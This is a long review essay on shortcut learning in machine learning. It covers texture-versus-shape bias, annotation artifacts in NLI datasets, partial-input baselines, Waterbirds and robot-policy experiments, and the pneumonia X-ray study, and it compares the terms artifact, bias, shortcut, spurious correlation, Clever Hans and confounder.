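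Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, dispute the measurements because the share of shape answers is only a ratio. A model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%, and a model can appear to rely more on shape merely because it has become worse at recognizing texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that testing a model on images with conflicting cues shows which cue it prefers, but not how much it needs either one to classify ordinary images. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They concluded that CNNs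 rely mainly on local shape. In satellite and aerial images, however, texture mattered much more, probably because fields and residential areas look like textures.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. They estimated damage by how much harder it became to separate the categories using a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture after all. But besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping. Even without matched damage, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring, so that replacement may explain much of the reversal.

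This dispute is about how much weight the networks give to texture, and no one in it needs to claim that they should give it none. Training doesn't always fix that weight. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that asking a vision-language model for the shape or the texture shifted its answers toward the one requested, without significantly affecting its accuracy.

### Necessary and sufficient features

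Joshi and colleagues express the difference between the director's name and "not" as two probabilities borrowed from the literature on causation. Both concern the correct label, not a model's answer.

The probability of necessity (PN) is how often examples with both the feature and the label change label when the feature is replaced with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often examples with neither the feature nor the label acquire the label when the feature is added.

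As a small example, take the premise "The dog is asleep" and six equally common hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Label | With "not" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep | Entailment | The dog is not asleep | Contradiction |
| The dog is awake | Contradiction | The dog is not awake | Entailment |
| The dog is brown | Neutral | The dog is not brown | Neutral |

The only starting point for the PN of "not" for contradiction is "The dog is not asleep". Removing "not" turns it into an entailment, so PN is 1. The starting points for PS are the two non-contradictions without "not", "The dog is asleep" and "The dog is brown". Adding "not" makes the first a contradiction and leaves the second neutral, so PS is 0.5. In this small world, "not" is necessary for contradiction but not sufficient. Two exclamation marks at the end of a hypothesis would have a PN and a PS of 0 for every label.

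In real data, someone has to judge the new labels. Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 random examples and labeled the results themselves. They estimated a PN of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. The sample is too small to rank the first two, but the gap between them and punctuation is large.

They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS and call the feature spurious if this value is above zero. In the example, "not" scores 0.5 and the exclamation marks score 1, so both are spurious. They concede that almost any feature of language may be spurious by this definition, because context can nearly always change its effect. A model should ignore a spurious feature if its PN is low, because the feature is irrelevant, but if its PN is high, the model needs the feature along with others.

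### What a model loses by ignoring a cue

Suppose a model reads the six hypotheses perfectly except that it can't see "not". It can't distinguish "asleep" from "not asleep" or "awake" from "not awake", so it gets at most one of each pair right, which with the two neutral hypotheses makes at most four out of six. A model that sees "not" but predicts contradiction whenever it appears also gets four right, the three hypotheses without "not" and "The dog is not asleep". Hiding the word therefore gives no better accuracy here than the rule it was meant to prevent. Hiding exclamation marks would not reduce accuracy.

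Joshi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to a quarter of the hypotheses in MultiNLI; 90% of the hypotheses they changed were neutral. Their necessary feature was word overlap. They trained the network on balanced data, in which neither feature predicted the label. Then they erased each feature from the network's internal representations by repeatedly removing the directions that a simple classifier could use to detect it. Erasing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy. Once they had largely erased overlap, after about 300 rounds, accuracy fell sharply on examples with high overlap and no entailment, where erasure should help.

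*UNMASK* reports similar damage from LEACE, another method for erasing a feature from a network's representations. LEACE improved BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment classes of HANS, but BERT's accuracy on entailment was only 72%, compared with more than 97% under almost every other method.

Balancing the data is gentler, but it doesn't make a necessary feature irrelevant. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap examples with balanced labels and tested it on low-overlap examples. It did poorly, especially on entailment, although overlap didn't predict the label during training. The two groups require different knowledge, such as synonyms to recognize that "the whole week" means "the entire week" and geography to infer that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place. When the groups instead differed in whether they contained "!!", a model trained on one did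 about as well on the other.

They also measured how easily a simple classifier could read each feature from the network after different kinds of training. The table gives their compression scores, where a higher number means the feature is easier to read.

| Training | Negation | Word overlap | Added "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
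| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

The last four rows are methods that weaken the link between feature and label, such as deleting examples (subsampling) or concentrating on the group with the worst results (group DRO). None of them made negation or overlap harder to detect inside the network, and most made them slightly easier to detect. This makes sense if the network has learned to combine the feature with others, since recognizing "not good" involves recognizing "not". So debiasing may have worked even if a researcher can still find negation inside the model.

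Joshi and colleagues conclude that an irrelevant feature becomes harder to read after debiasing. The table supports this for subsampling and group DRO. Product of experts has a small effect, and debiased focal loss makes the feature slightly easier to read.

### Is the grass evidence?

In the cow and camel photographs, rule M uses the animal's shape when it is clear and the background when it isn't. Replacing grass with sand never turns a cow into a camel, so the background has a PN and a PS of 0. Joshi and colleagues' scheme would therefore put it with the director's name, among the features a model should ignore. But the shape rule, which ignores the background, scores eight points lower than rule M on photographs like the training ones. Unlike "not", which is part of what makes a sentence a contradiction, grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow, but it is a clue when fog hides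 the animal.

A defender of rule M can say that it uses the background only when it has nothing better. McCoy and colleagues mention a network that usually recognized monkeys but could label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars had appeared with humans in its training images. Rule M would not make that mistake with a clearly visible animal. In fog, its answer is also the most probable one, as long as most animals stand on their usual background.

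A critic can reply that in fog, rule M's answer doesn't depend on the animal. The rule answers "cow" with the same confidence for a clearly visible animal and for a gray shape in a meadow, so a user can't tell which answers depend on the animal.

Part of this is a factual disagreement about whether the animals will keep appearing against their usual backgrounds, and new photographs can settle it. Even if both sides agree that 90% of them always will, the critic can still object that an answer about an animal must rest on the animal itself. The defender accepts anything that makes the answer more likely to be right. If the critic is right, the background should get no weight at all. Otherwise, the only remaining questions are about the rule, such as how much the background should count and when.

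Which premise is better depends on how the answers will be used. For a total count of cows and camels, the defender's seems right. But suppose a biologist uses the classifier to find out how often these animals leave their usual surroundings. The true figure in the 1,000 photographs is 10%. Rule M gives 8%, because it assigns every unclear animal to its usual place, so its own assumption becomes part of the result. The shape rule does worse, giving 18%, because its random guesses scatter unclear animals across both backgrounds. A rule that used the shape and classified only the 800 photographs without fog would give exactly 10%.

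## Claims about a dataset and claims about a model

A critic who objects to a model treating "not" as proof of contradiction assumes that the model does so. The evidence is often a pattern in the training data, a test on part of the input, or lower accuracy on new data, none of which directly shows the model's decision rule.

### From a cue in the data to a model that uses it

To find out whether full NLI models were using the clues in the hypotheses, Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into Easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard examples, which it got wrong. They then trained three strong models of the time on both the premise and the hypothesis and scored them on each set. The best, DIIN, got 93.4% of the Easy examples right but only 72.7% of the Hard ones. On MultiNLI's matched test set, it scored 87.6% on Easy examples and 64.1% on Hard ones.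 The researchers concluded that the models owed the bulk of their success to Easy examples and "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis".

The first part of this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Easy examples make up 67% of the SNLI test set, so a model equally accurate on Easy and Hard examples would get 67% of its correct answers from the Easy ones. DIIN gets 72% of its correct answers from them. A model that gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0% on the Hard set, which contains only examples the classifier got wrong. DIIN must therefore have used the premise for many of its answers.

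The cow and camel photographs can be split similarly into animals on their usual background (Easy) and the rest (Hard). DIIN's results look most like those of rule M, which scores 100% and 80%, and which would mean that DIIN uses the cue some of the time. But rule S can also produce them without ever using the background. If fog hid 13% of the animals in the Easy photographs and 55% in the Hard ones, rule S would score 93.5% and 72.5%.

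SNLI may contain something like this fog. Some Easy examples are easy for good reasons. For instance, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, "animal" is a more general word for "dog". Examples with a doubtful or mistaken label probably end up in the Hard set, since neither a hypothesis-only classifier nor a careful reader is likely to give the recorded answer.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, provide some evidence on this. They made the cue nearly useless in training by giving more weight to the exceptions. If *P*(*y* | *h*) is the probability of the label *y* given only the hypothesis *h*, the weight of an example is

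*w* = 1 / [(1 − ε) *P*(*y* | *h*) + ε]

With ε = 0, an example whose label has a 90% probability given the hypothesis gets a weight of 1.1, and one whose label has a 0.1% probability gets a weight of 1,000. Setting ε to 0.01 reduces the second weight to 91, which keeps a few odd examples or bad probability estimates from dominating training.

With these weights, a hypothesis-only model did little better than chance on SNLI. DIIN's accuracy on the Easy set fell from 93.5% to 80.7%, which suggests that it had been using the hypothesis cue there. Its accuracy on the Hard set, where the cue points to the wrong answer, rose only from 73.8% to 75.4%. If the cue had caused most of the errors on that set, weakening it should have helped more. Reweighting has a drawback, though, because the model effectively learns from fewer examples, and on MultiNLI accuracy on the Hard set fell from 66.2% to 62.2%.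 So DIIN probably relied on the cue, but this doesn't explain most of its errors on the Hard set.

### Editing the premise

A more direct test is to change the premise so that the correct label changes, and see whether the model's answer changes to match. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran this test on RoBERTa, which scored 70% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone and 91% from both sentences. They chose test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts, and rewrote only the premises, by hand.

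In one original premise, a little girl walks an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the edited premise, an ox carries her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is now entailed. There were 50 edits for each of the six possible label changes. The table shows the accuracy of the full RoBERTa model, which was trained only on ordinary SNLI.

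| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A model that ignored the premise would have repeated the old labels and scored close to zero. A word-counting model that saw both sentences scored 16%. In a second dataset, where a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, RoBERTa followed about 75% of the edits. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might ignore part of the input but not that it does.

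Srikanth and Rudinger give strong evidence that RoBERTa uses the premise, but weaker evidence that it doesn't also use the hypothesis cue, since a model can use both. The 73% accuracy is well below RoBERTa's usual 91%, and though they describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, it is 42% in one cell. RoBERTa may have learned to treat the extra details typical of SNLI's neutral hypotheses as a sign of the neutral label, even when the new premise states them. Their plots include some examples where the model stayed confident in the old label after the edit.

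### Current models with part of the input missing

The 2018 classifiers learned SNLI's patterns from thousands of labeled hypotheses. Without such training, current language models can do well when given only part of an input, possibly for a different reason. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models the answer choices from multiple-choice tests without the questions, and all twelve beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%.

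They then read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces. In some, the models used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the models chose the right answer, compared with 9% when they chose the wrong one. Working out a question from its answers takes knowledge of science, which is what the test is meant to measure.

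A written trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, although these traces passed three standard checks. Balepur and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the questions during training. In that case, the guessed question would match the real one because the model remembered it.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) turns the distinction into a test. It flags a question as having a shortcut only if a majority of three models picks the right answer from the choices alone *and* the question those models infer differs from the real one. Suppose the choices are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. Choosing the soda can because it is the only drink would count as a shortcut, but choosing it because the question is probably about recycling would not. The tool's best automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of a sample, compared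 with 64% for a judge that always answered "no shortcut".

Researchers have run similar tests on models that answer questions about images. *MIRAGE* (2026) defines a "mirage score" as a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. Frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and they often described images that nobody had given them. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and video and 6.6% without them on the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), for a mirage score of 0.12. In three blind attempts, the model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times, as one would expect from lucky guesses. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), accuracy fell by 34 to 61 percentage points without the images. Much of the difference between these results must come from the benchmarks and not from how much the models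 use images in general.

Guessing also inflates these figures. A model that gets 50% on four-choice questions with the images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 0.5. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) examined another common rule, which flags a question if at least one of several models answers it correctly without the image. With five models, the rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but five random guessers would have flagged about 70%.

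Even an accurate mirage score doesn't measure how much a model ignores images when it has them. If a model scores 80% with the images and 60% without them, the images must have changed its answer on at least 20% of the questions. On the rest, it may have used the image and reached the same answer it would have guessed without it.

### Patterns that partial-input tests miss

Some artifacts can't be detected with any model that gets only part of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with two modified versions of SNLI. In one, every example appears three times, once with each label, and the name of the label replaces the premise. Every hypothesis then appears equally often with each label, so a hypothesis-only model can't beat chance, but a model that also gets the premise can read the label from it.

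A premise-only model would detect this, so in the other version they split the clue between the two sentences. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the pair determines the label.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
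| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so neither sentence's code word predicts the label by itself. But a model can learn the nine combinations and get every example right without understanding any English.

Nobody would build a real dataset this way, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a natural example in SNLI. A BERT model got 70.1% right from the hypotheses alone, and 74.6% when it was also given the last noun of the premise. They write that the noun solves 15% of the hard examples, because the extra 4.5 points are 15% of the 29.9 points that the hypothesis-only model missed. In one example, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". People in photographs with cameras tend to smile, and the model correctly predicted contradiction.

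They call the pattern an artifact because the noun seems useless to a human reader, which fits the camera but not every case. In their other example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys". A person would also find that hypothesis more plausible after learning that the caption mentions a train. A noun from the premise is part of the evidence that the task requires, so some of the 4.5 points may come from ordinary inference. The synthetic datasets are still enough to prove the logical point. Word overlap, the cue behind HANS, is a more familiar example, since nobody can measure the overlap of two sentences by looking at one.

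Dataset builders sometimes remove the examples that partial-input models can solve. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a set of multiple-choice questions about how a scene continues, whose makers chose the wrong answers to fool such models. BERT later solved it easily using the full input. The filtering had only ensured that the questions were too hard for the models used as filters.

### What a drop in accuracy identifies

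Harder pictures and a misleading cue can each lower a model's accuracy on new data, and can even produce the same score. Suppose that in a new set of cow and camel photographs, 80% of the animals stand on their usual background, down from 90%, and 60% have a clear shape, down from 80%. The shape is clear equally often on both kinds of background.

| Rule | Original photographs | New photographs | New, usual background | New, unusual background |
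|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| S (shape) | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| M (mixed) | 98% | 92% | 100% | 60% |

Rules B and S each lose ten points, B because more animals stand in unusual places and S because more animals are hard to see. The first two columns alone are not enough to tell B from S. Rule M loses the least.

Splitting the photographs by background separates the rules here, and many researchers report worst-group accuracy. But worst-group accuracy can mislead in the same way. Suppose the animals in unusual places are also farther from the camera, so that the shape is clear in 70% of the photographs with the usual background and only 20% of the others. Overall, 60% are still clear and rule S still scores 80%, but it scores 85% on the usual background and 60% on the unusual one. Its worst-group accuracy is then as low as rule M's in the table.

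Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained one network on the usual Waterbirds images and another on the same kind of birds against plain grey. On ordinary test images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% for the first network and 75.2% for the second. The second scored 95.5% on grey test images, so it lost about 20 points when the backgrounds appeared, even though its training images could not have taught it that water goes with waterbirds. The unfamiliar backgrounds may have interfered with its recognition of the birds, or it may have picked up an association from ImageNet, on which it was pretrained. Either way, a low worst-group score on Waterbirds doesn't by itself show that a network learned the correlation in the Waterbirds training set.

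### What a network represents and what it uses

The network trained on the usual Waterbirds images did rely on the scenery, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that it had also learned a lot about birds. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they tested it on grey backgrounds. Another network, trained on images where every bird had a matching background, scored 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on grey ones.

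The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer adds these up with weights to get a score for each label. Suppose a network has just two features, one for the bird and one for the background, each equal to +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer computes bird + 2 × background, a waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, and the network calls it a landbird. If the last layer instead computes 2 × bird + background from the same features, the picture gets 2 − 1 = +1, and the network correctly calls it a waterbird.

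Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept everything except the last layer and trained a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group, a method they call Deep Feature Reweighting. The table gives accuracy before and after this retraining on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| Dataset | Misleading cue | Worst group | Average |
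|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mention of a group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, this slightly beat group DRO, which trains the whole network. Average accuracy fell because the cue is still useful for most images and comments.

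The new last layer needs balanced data, so the method shows what someone can extract from the network with extra information, not what the network would do by itself. The method also fails when the intended feature is much harder to learn than the cue and the correlation is perfect. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and another picture below. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks followed the digit and got 0% of the worst group right. A new classifier could still read the lower picture from the networks' features when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much worse when it showed a car or a truck. A new last layer also raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers only from 21.4% to 34.0%, far less than training from scratch on repainted images did, so the preference for texture isn't only in the last layer.

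*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used the same retraining to measure how well different networks represent the intended feature. Ordinary training did about as well as methods designed for robustness, but architecture and pretraining made a large difference.

"The model has learned the spurious feature" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the network's internal representation contains the feature, which is true of many networks that classify well, or that the feature strongly affects the network's answers, and a correlation in the dataset doesn't establish either claim.

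### Crossing the cue with the task

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a cue is to make the cue and the task call for different answers. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Each model trained on two tasks. In one simulator, it had to pick up one of two bowls, and each task had its own camera angle. In another, it had to place a cube on the left or the right, with a brown background for the left and a white one for the right. The model could succeed in training by looking at the scene and ignoring the instruction. The test then paired each task's instruction with the other task's camera angle or background.

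They recorded how often the robot did the task it was told to do, and the "shortcut rate", the share of swapped trials in which it attempted the task that matched the scenery. The robot could also do neither.

| Model | Bowls: success, familiar pairs | Success, swapped | Shortcut rate | Cube: success, familiar pairs | Success, swapped | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 98% | 5% | 0% |
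| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| π₀ | 70% | 0% | 99% | 94% | 0% | 100% |

All three models were trained on the same demonstrations, but π₀ followed the scenery almost every time and SmolVLA never did. The two SmolVLA models differ only in the pretrained network that processes the images and text. Results varied even between training runs of the same model. The bowl result for SmolVLA-V1 is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

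SmolVLA's results also show that a drop in success is not enough to infer that a model relies on the background. Its success on the cube task fell from 98% to 5%, about as much as π₀'s, yet it never attempted the task that matched the background. In most of the swapped trials, it did neither task. The unfamiliar combination evidently disrupted it in some other way, but a researcher who saw only the success rates would have concluded that it used a background shortcut.

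This distinction requires a third possible answer. With only two labels, "cow" and "camel", every wrong answer on an animal in an unusual place matches the background. Rule S gets 10% of these photographs wrong by chance because of fog, so its shortcut rate would be 10% even though fog caused the errors. If "horse" were also a possible answer, some of the errors would be "horse", and an excess of answers matching the background would be better evidence that a rule used it.

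Gerigk and colleagues then tried to correct the models with "task scrubbing", which keeps changing how the network represents the scenery during training so that the instruction becomes the more reliable guide. On the bowl task, π₀'s shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, and its success on swapped pairs rose from 0% to 48%. The researchers could still read the task from the network's image features afterward, so the network had kept the cue but stopped acting on it. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because they chose the strength of the method partly by its results on swapped pairs. They also tested only two tasks at a time. For another model, π₀.₅, the method worked in two of three training runs, but in the other the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%.

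A researcher can change one detail in a text and see whether a model's answer changes, but this test needs a baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that changing a patient's gender in a set of medical questions changed a language model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing the questions changed it 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The paper also reanalyzed an earlier study, which had reported that models were sensitive to patients' demographics and writing style. With a baseline for ordinary sensitivity, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

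Rule S illustrates the problem if it makes a new random guess each time it sees an unclear photograph. When an editor swaps the backgrounds of the 1,000 original photographs, S changes its answer on about half of the 200 unclear ones, or 10% of the total, although it ignores the background. It would also change about 10% of its answers if it saw the same unedited photographs twice. Rule M changes 20% of its answers after the swap and none when it sees the same photographs again.

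## One case described in five vocabularies, and proposals to unify them

Geirhos and colleagues use a pneumonia classifier from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) as an example of shortcut learning. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* trained neural networks on chest X-rays from large hospital systems and tested them on new X-rays from the same and other hospitals. Researchers from several communities now cite the study, usually under their own community's term, which makes it useful for comparing the terms.

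### What the pneumonia study found

The study used 158,323 X-rays. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the 42,396 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of the 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 1.0% of the 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUC on new images, which measures how reliably it ranks images with pneumonia above images without it.

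| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of their images but only 0.815 on Indiana's. On images from either training hospital alone, it did about as well as the network trained only there. Much of the 0.931 comes from the mixture, because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images but only 20% of the images without pneumonia. Ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gives an AUC of 0.861.

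A network can score high on the mixture without having learned these rates. The network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the mixture, higher than on either hospital alone, although its training images couldn't have taught it how the hospitals differ. It must have tended to give Mount Sinai's images higher scores for some other reason.

Zech and colleagues therefore deliberately varied the hospitals' pneumonia rates. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals. The second column below, calculated from these rates, gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

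| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on those two hospitals and the worse it did at Indiana. This is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

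The metal token comes from a different experiment, in which Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right on more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps for NIH images highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network didn't need the token, because when the researchers divided images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

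Later accounts often treat the two networks as one. Ye and colleagues write that pneumonia models often depend on cues like metal tokens "instead of learning the actual pathological features". Delzer and Bender write that a pneumonia model relied on hospital-specific markers rather than on lung pathology. Zech and colleagues never tested whether the pneumonia network used the token. Within Mount Sinai, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network still had an AUC of 0.805. It might have used finer cues there, since a third network could tell inpatient scans from emergency scans perfectly, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). But knowing the department would give an AUC of only about 0.51, so the network probably learned something about lungs as well.

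### The finding in each of the five words

The table describes the finding once with each word, using the five kinds of claim from the cow and camel example.

| Word | Description | Claims | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The scans contain traces of each hospital's procedures, and the traces go with the diagnosis | Association, origin | Nearly perfect identification of hospitals; different pneumonia rates |
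| Bias | The pooled dataset is an unrepresentative sample of patients | Association, origin | 34.2% pneumonia at one hospital and 1.2% at another |
| Shortcut | The network learned to use the hospital, which doesn't help elsewhere | Reliance, transfer, legitimacy | Five sets with different rates; lower scores at Indiana |
| Spurious correlation | Hospital and pneumonia go together, but a diagnosis shouldn't depend on that | Association, legitimacy | Different pneumonia rates; AUC of 0.861 from the hospital alone |
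| Clever Hans | The network seems to diagnose pneumonia but responds to something else | Reliance, legitimacy | Five sets with different rates; heatmaps, but only of the hospital-naming network |

The study cannot settle the legitimacy claims, which depend on what people want from a diagnosis. The words also point to different remedies.

Someone who calls the problem an artifact would try to change how hospitals produce the data, for instance by standardizing tokens, scanners and image processing. This would remove only part of the association, because the hospitals' patients also differed. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The labels contributed too, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted a scan as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia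 as a possibility. Some of the hospital's high pneumonia rate is therefore an artifact in the laboratory sense. Zech and colleagues could not tell how much each source contributed.

The word "bias" suggests rebalancing the sample. In the set with equal rates, the gap between the two familiar hospitals and Indiana almost disappeared (0.739 and 0.732), and the network did better at Indiana than the networks trained on unequal rates. But the network trained on all the images, with their original imbalance, scored 0.815 there. The comparison is rough, because that network had many more images to learn from and Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Even so, the result is a reason not to discard most of a dataset to balance it.

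If the problem is a shortcut, the natural response is to retrain the network so that it stops relying on which hospital an image came from. The experiment with different rates justifies retraining the networks it tested. For the network trained on all the images, the evidence is indirect, because nobody showed it the same lungs with another hospital's traces. It also transferred to Indiana at least as well as the networks trained on one hospital, so it "failed" there only by comparison with its own inflated score on the mixture.

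The term "spurious correlation" suggests testing whether the correlation holds elsewhere. Zech and colleagues recommend testing at a varied collection of outside hospitals, but their example of collapsed lungs shows that passing such a test would not always be enough. X-rays of collapsed lungs often include the chest tube used to treat them, so a network could learn to detect the tube. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the network might do well at all of them and still miss emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

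Someone who suspects a Clever Hans effect would want explanations of the pneumonia network itself. Heatmaps might not reveal much here, because most regions of an image carry information about the hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency scans were also in inverted colors, with air in white, which affects the whole image. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images.

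### The misuse of "confounder"

Zech and colleagues mostly describe the problem with a sixth word, "confounding". In statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In machine learning, people often use "confounder" for the misleading cue itself.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains the difference with the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Suppose a bird's appearance and abilities determine both where it lives and which kind of bird it is. Then the confounder is these characteristics, which the classifier is supposed to use, and the background is only an effect of them. Common usage reverses this by calling the background the confounder. A statistician told to "control for the confounder" would compare only birds with the same characteristics, leaving nothing to classify.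 Steinmann and colleagues recommend reserving "confounder" for its causal meaning.

In the X-ray study, the hospital is a plausible confounder because it determines which token the technicians use and, through its patients and labels, how many scans are positive. When Zech and colleagues write that hospital systems and departments may confound predictions, they use "confound" in close to its causal sense.

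Delzer and Bender use "confounder" for the cue. They chose "confounder label" over the earlier term "artifact label" because not all their cues are artifacts. That is a good reason to drop "artifact", but "confounder" doesn't fit all their cues either. One task is to classify ovarian follicles as "primordial" or "growing", and they call the follicle's size the confounder. Follicles get bigger as they grow, so size is an effect of what the network has to predict.

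A cue can also fail when there is no confounder. A fever raises the reading on a thermometer, so the reading predicts the fever until somebody warms the thermometer. Medicine that lowers the fever doesn't make the prediction unreliable, because it lowers the reading too. Steinmann and colleagues use a chain of causes to show that a cue can fail without a confounder, but they write that predicting a cause from its effect becomes unreliable when someone intervenes on the *cause*, when it should be the *effect*.

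### Three schemes for the other words

Steinmann and colleagues also offer the most careful scheme for the remaining terms. They reserve "spurious correlation" for the data and "shortcut" for the model. They treat bias mainly as a source of unwanted correlations, whether it comes from sampling, measurement or history, and they consider Clever Hans behavior the same as a shortcut.

With this scheme, a reader knows what kind of evidence to ask for. In the X-ray study, the different pneumonia rates establish the correlation, but the experiment with the five sets is needed to argue for the shortcut. However, "artifact" has no defined place in the scheme, and treating "bias" as an origin leaves out much of what people mean by an unfair model. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject historical biases for other reasons than they reject backgrounds, but say that the technical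 differences are small. That is useful for choosing a method, but less useful for deciding whether a model is fair enough to use.

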